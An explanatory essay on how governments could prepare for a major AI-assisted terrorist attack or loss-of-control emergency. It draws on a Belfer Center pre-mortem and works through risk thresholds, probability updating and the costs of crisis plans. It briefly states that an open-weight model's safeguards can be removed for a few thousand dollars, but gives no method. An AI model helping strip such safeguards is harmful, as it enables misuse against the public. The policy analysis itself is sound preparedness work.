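In October 2026, researchers at Harvard's Belfer Center published a "pre-mortem" on a major AI-assisted terrorist attack. In a pre-mortem, people imagine that something has already gone wrong and work out how it happened. Stephen Casper, a computer scientist who co-wrote it, told the Harvard Gazette that the researchers hoped to help prevent such an attack or, if one happened, to speed up an informed discussion about preventing another.

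Their definition covers terrorist incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1bn of damage. They took these thresholds from some laws on advanced AI. An attack could meet them and still be far smaller than the catastrophes in the Delphi study of AI specialists, which began at a million deaths or $100bn of damage.

The two Belfer thresholds are also closer to each other. At $10m a life, 50 deaths equal a loss of $500m, about half the financial threshold, although serious injuries usually count for less than deaths. The Delphi study's two thresholds differ a hundredfold, so an official who uses the Belfer definition is less likely to confuse two very different kinds of event.

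Casper expects the attack to involve either an open-weight model, which anyone can download and alter, or a closed model with poor safeguards. He says people can remove an open model's safeguards for hundreds or a few thousand dollars. He estimates that open models are about six months behind the best closed ones, and suggests that an open model might match the hacking abilities of two leading closed systems by around Christmas 2026. Such a prediction is useful to planners because they can check it within months.

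His statements about the attack are less precise. He said that "something's eventually going to happen" and that there were "credible risks within months, or a year or two, if not now". Those words fit a wide range of probabilities. An annual chance of 5% would mean a 40% chance of at least one attack in ten years, while an annual chance of 50% would make one almost certain in that time.

Casper thought recent events had made the cyber danger fairly clear, but said there was more uncertainty about biological and chemical terrorism, because researchers publish less about it and no major incident has occurred. Planners should therefore not treat evidence that AI can hack computers as equally strong evidence that it can help somebody release a disease.

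A pre-mortem can be most useful for decisions that a government would otherwise make in a hurry. After an attack, ministers would have to find out which model the attackers used and whether copies were still available, and decide whether to restrict similar models. They would also face pressure to spend heavily on preventing a repeat. Officials can work out beforehand what evidence they would need for each decision.

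Officials can also work out how much a first disaster should change their estimate of the risk. Suppose they think there is a 90% chance that the annual probability of such attacks is 1%, and a 10% chance that it is 20%. Their overall estimate is then 2.9% a year. If an attack happens the next year, the probability that the higher figure is correct rises from 10% to 69%, and the overall estimate rises to about 14%.

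In this example, an attack would justify spending up to about five times as much on measures of the same kind, provided they still worked as well, but it would not justify treating another attack as certain. How much more to spend depends on the officials' starting beliefs. It is better to write those down before an attack, because afterwards many people will remember having thought it likely all along.

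### Too much money or no plan

There is little public evidence that governments have overspent on an extreme AI scenario. British and American officials have done more to list AI dangers than to pay for measures against them. Governments currently seem more likely to lack a workable plan for a loss of control than to overspend on one. They are better prepared for AI-assisted cyberattacks because they already have emergency teams, reporting systems and experience of earlier attacks.

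Government priorities could change quickly after a disaster. American planners wrote mostly about terrorism after the attacks of 2001, and a government that had just suffered an AI-assisted biological attack might spend heavily on that threat and neglect power cuts or fraud. British ministers found it hard to cut their vaccine order when swine flu proved mild, and money committed after an AI-assisted attack could also be hard to recover if ministers had signed long contracts.

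A written plan costs much less than a full defence programme, so it can be worthwhile even when the emergency is much less likely. Suppose a small team costs £2m a year to plan for an AI emergency that would cause £100bn of damage. If the plan would reduce that damage by 1%, or £1bn, the team breaks even when the annual probability of the emergency is 0.2%. The £200m grid programme discussed earlier needed a probability of 2% to break even.

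Governments can take the first steps at little cost. The pilot on AI crisis planning suggested that they choose a lead institution for each type of crisis in advance and check their contacts with AI companies and foreign regulators. Officials could also find out whether they have the legal power to make a data centre disconnect a dangerous system. They would learn from these steps even if they disagreed about how likely they were to need that power.

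A plan can also go out of date. The British government is now revising its "War Books", the classified plans for a national crisis, which it last updated in 2004. AI plans would need to be reviewed much more often, because the companies, models and emergency contacts can all change within a year.

A cheap plan will fail, however well officials have rehearsed it, if it relies on spare computers that no hospital owns or specialists nobody has hired. The House of Lords committee described British emergency planning as both underfunded and untested. An exercise can reveal which equipment and staff are missing, and officials can then estimate what each would cost and how much harm it would prevent.
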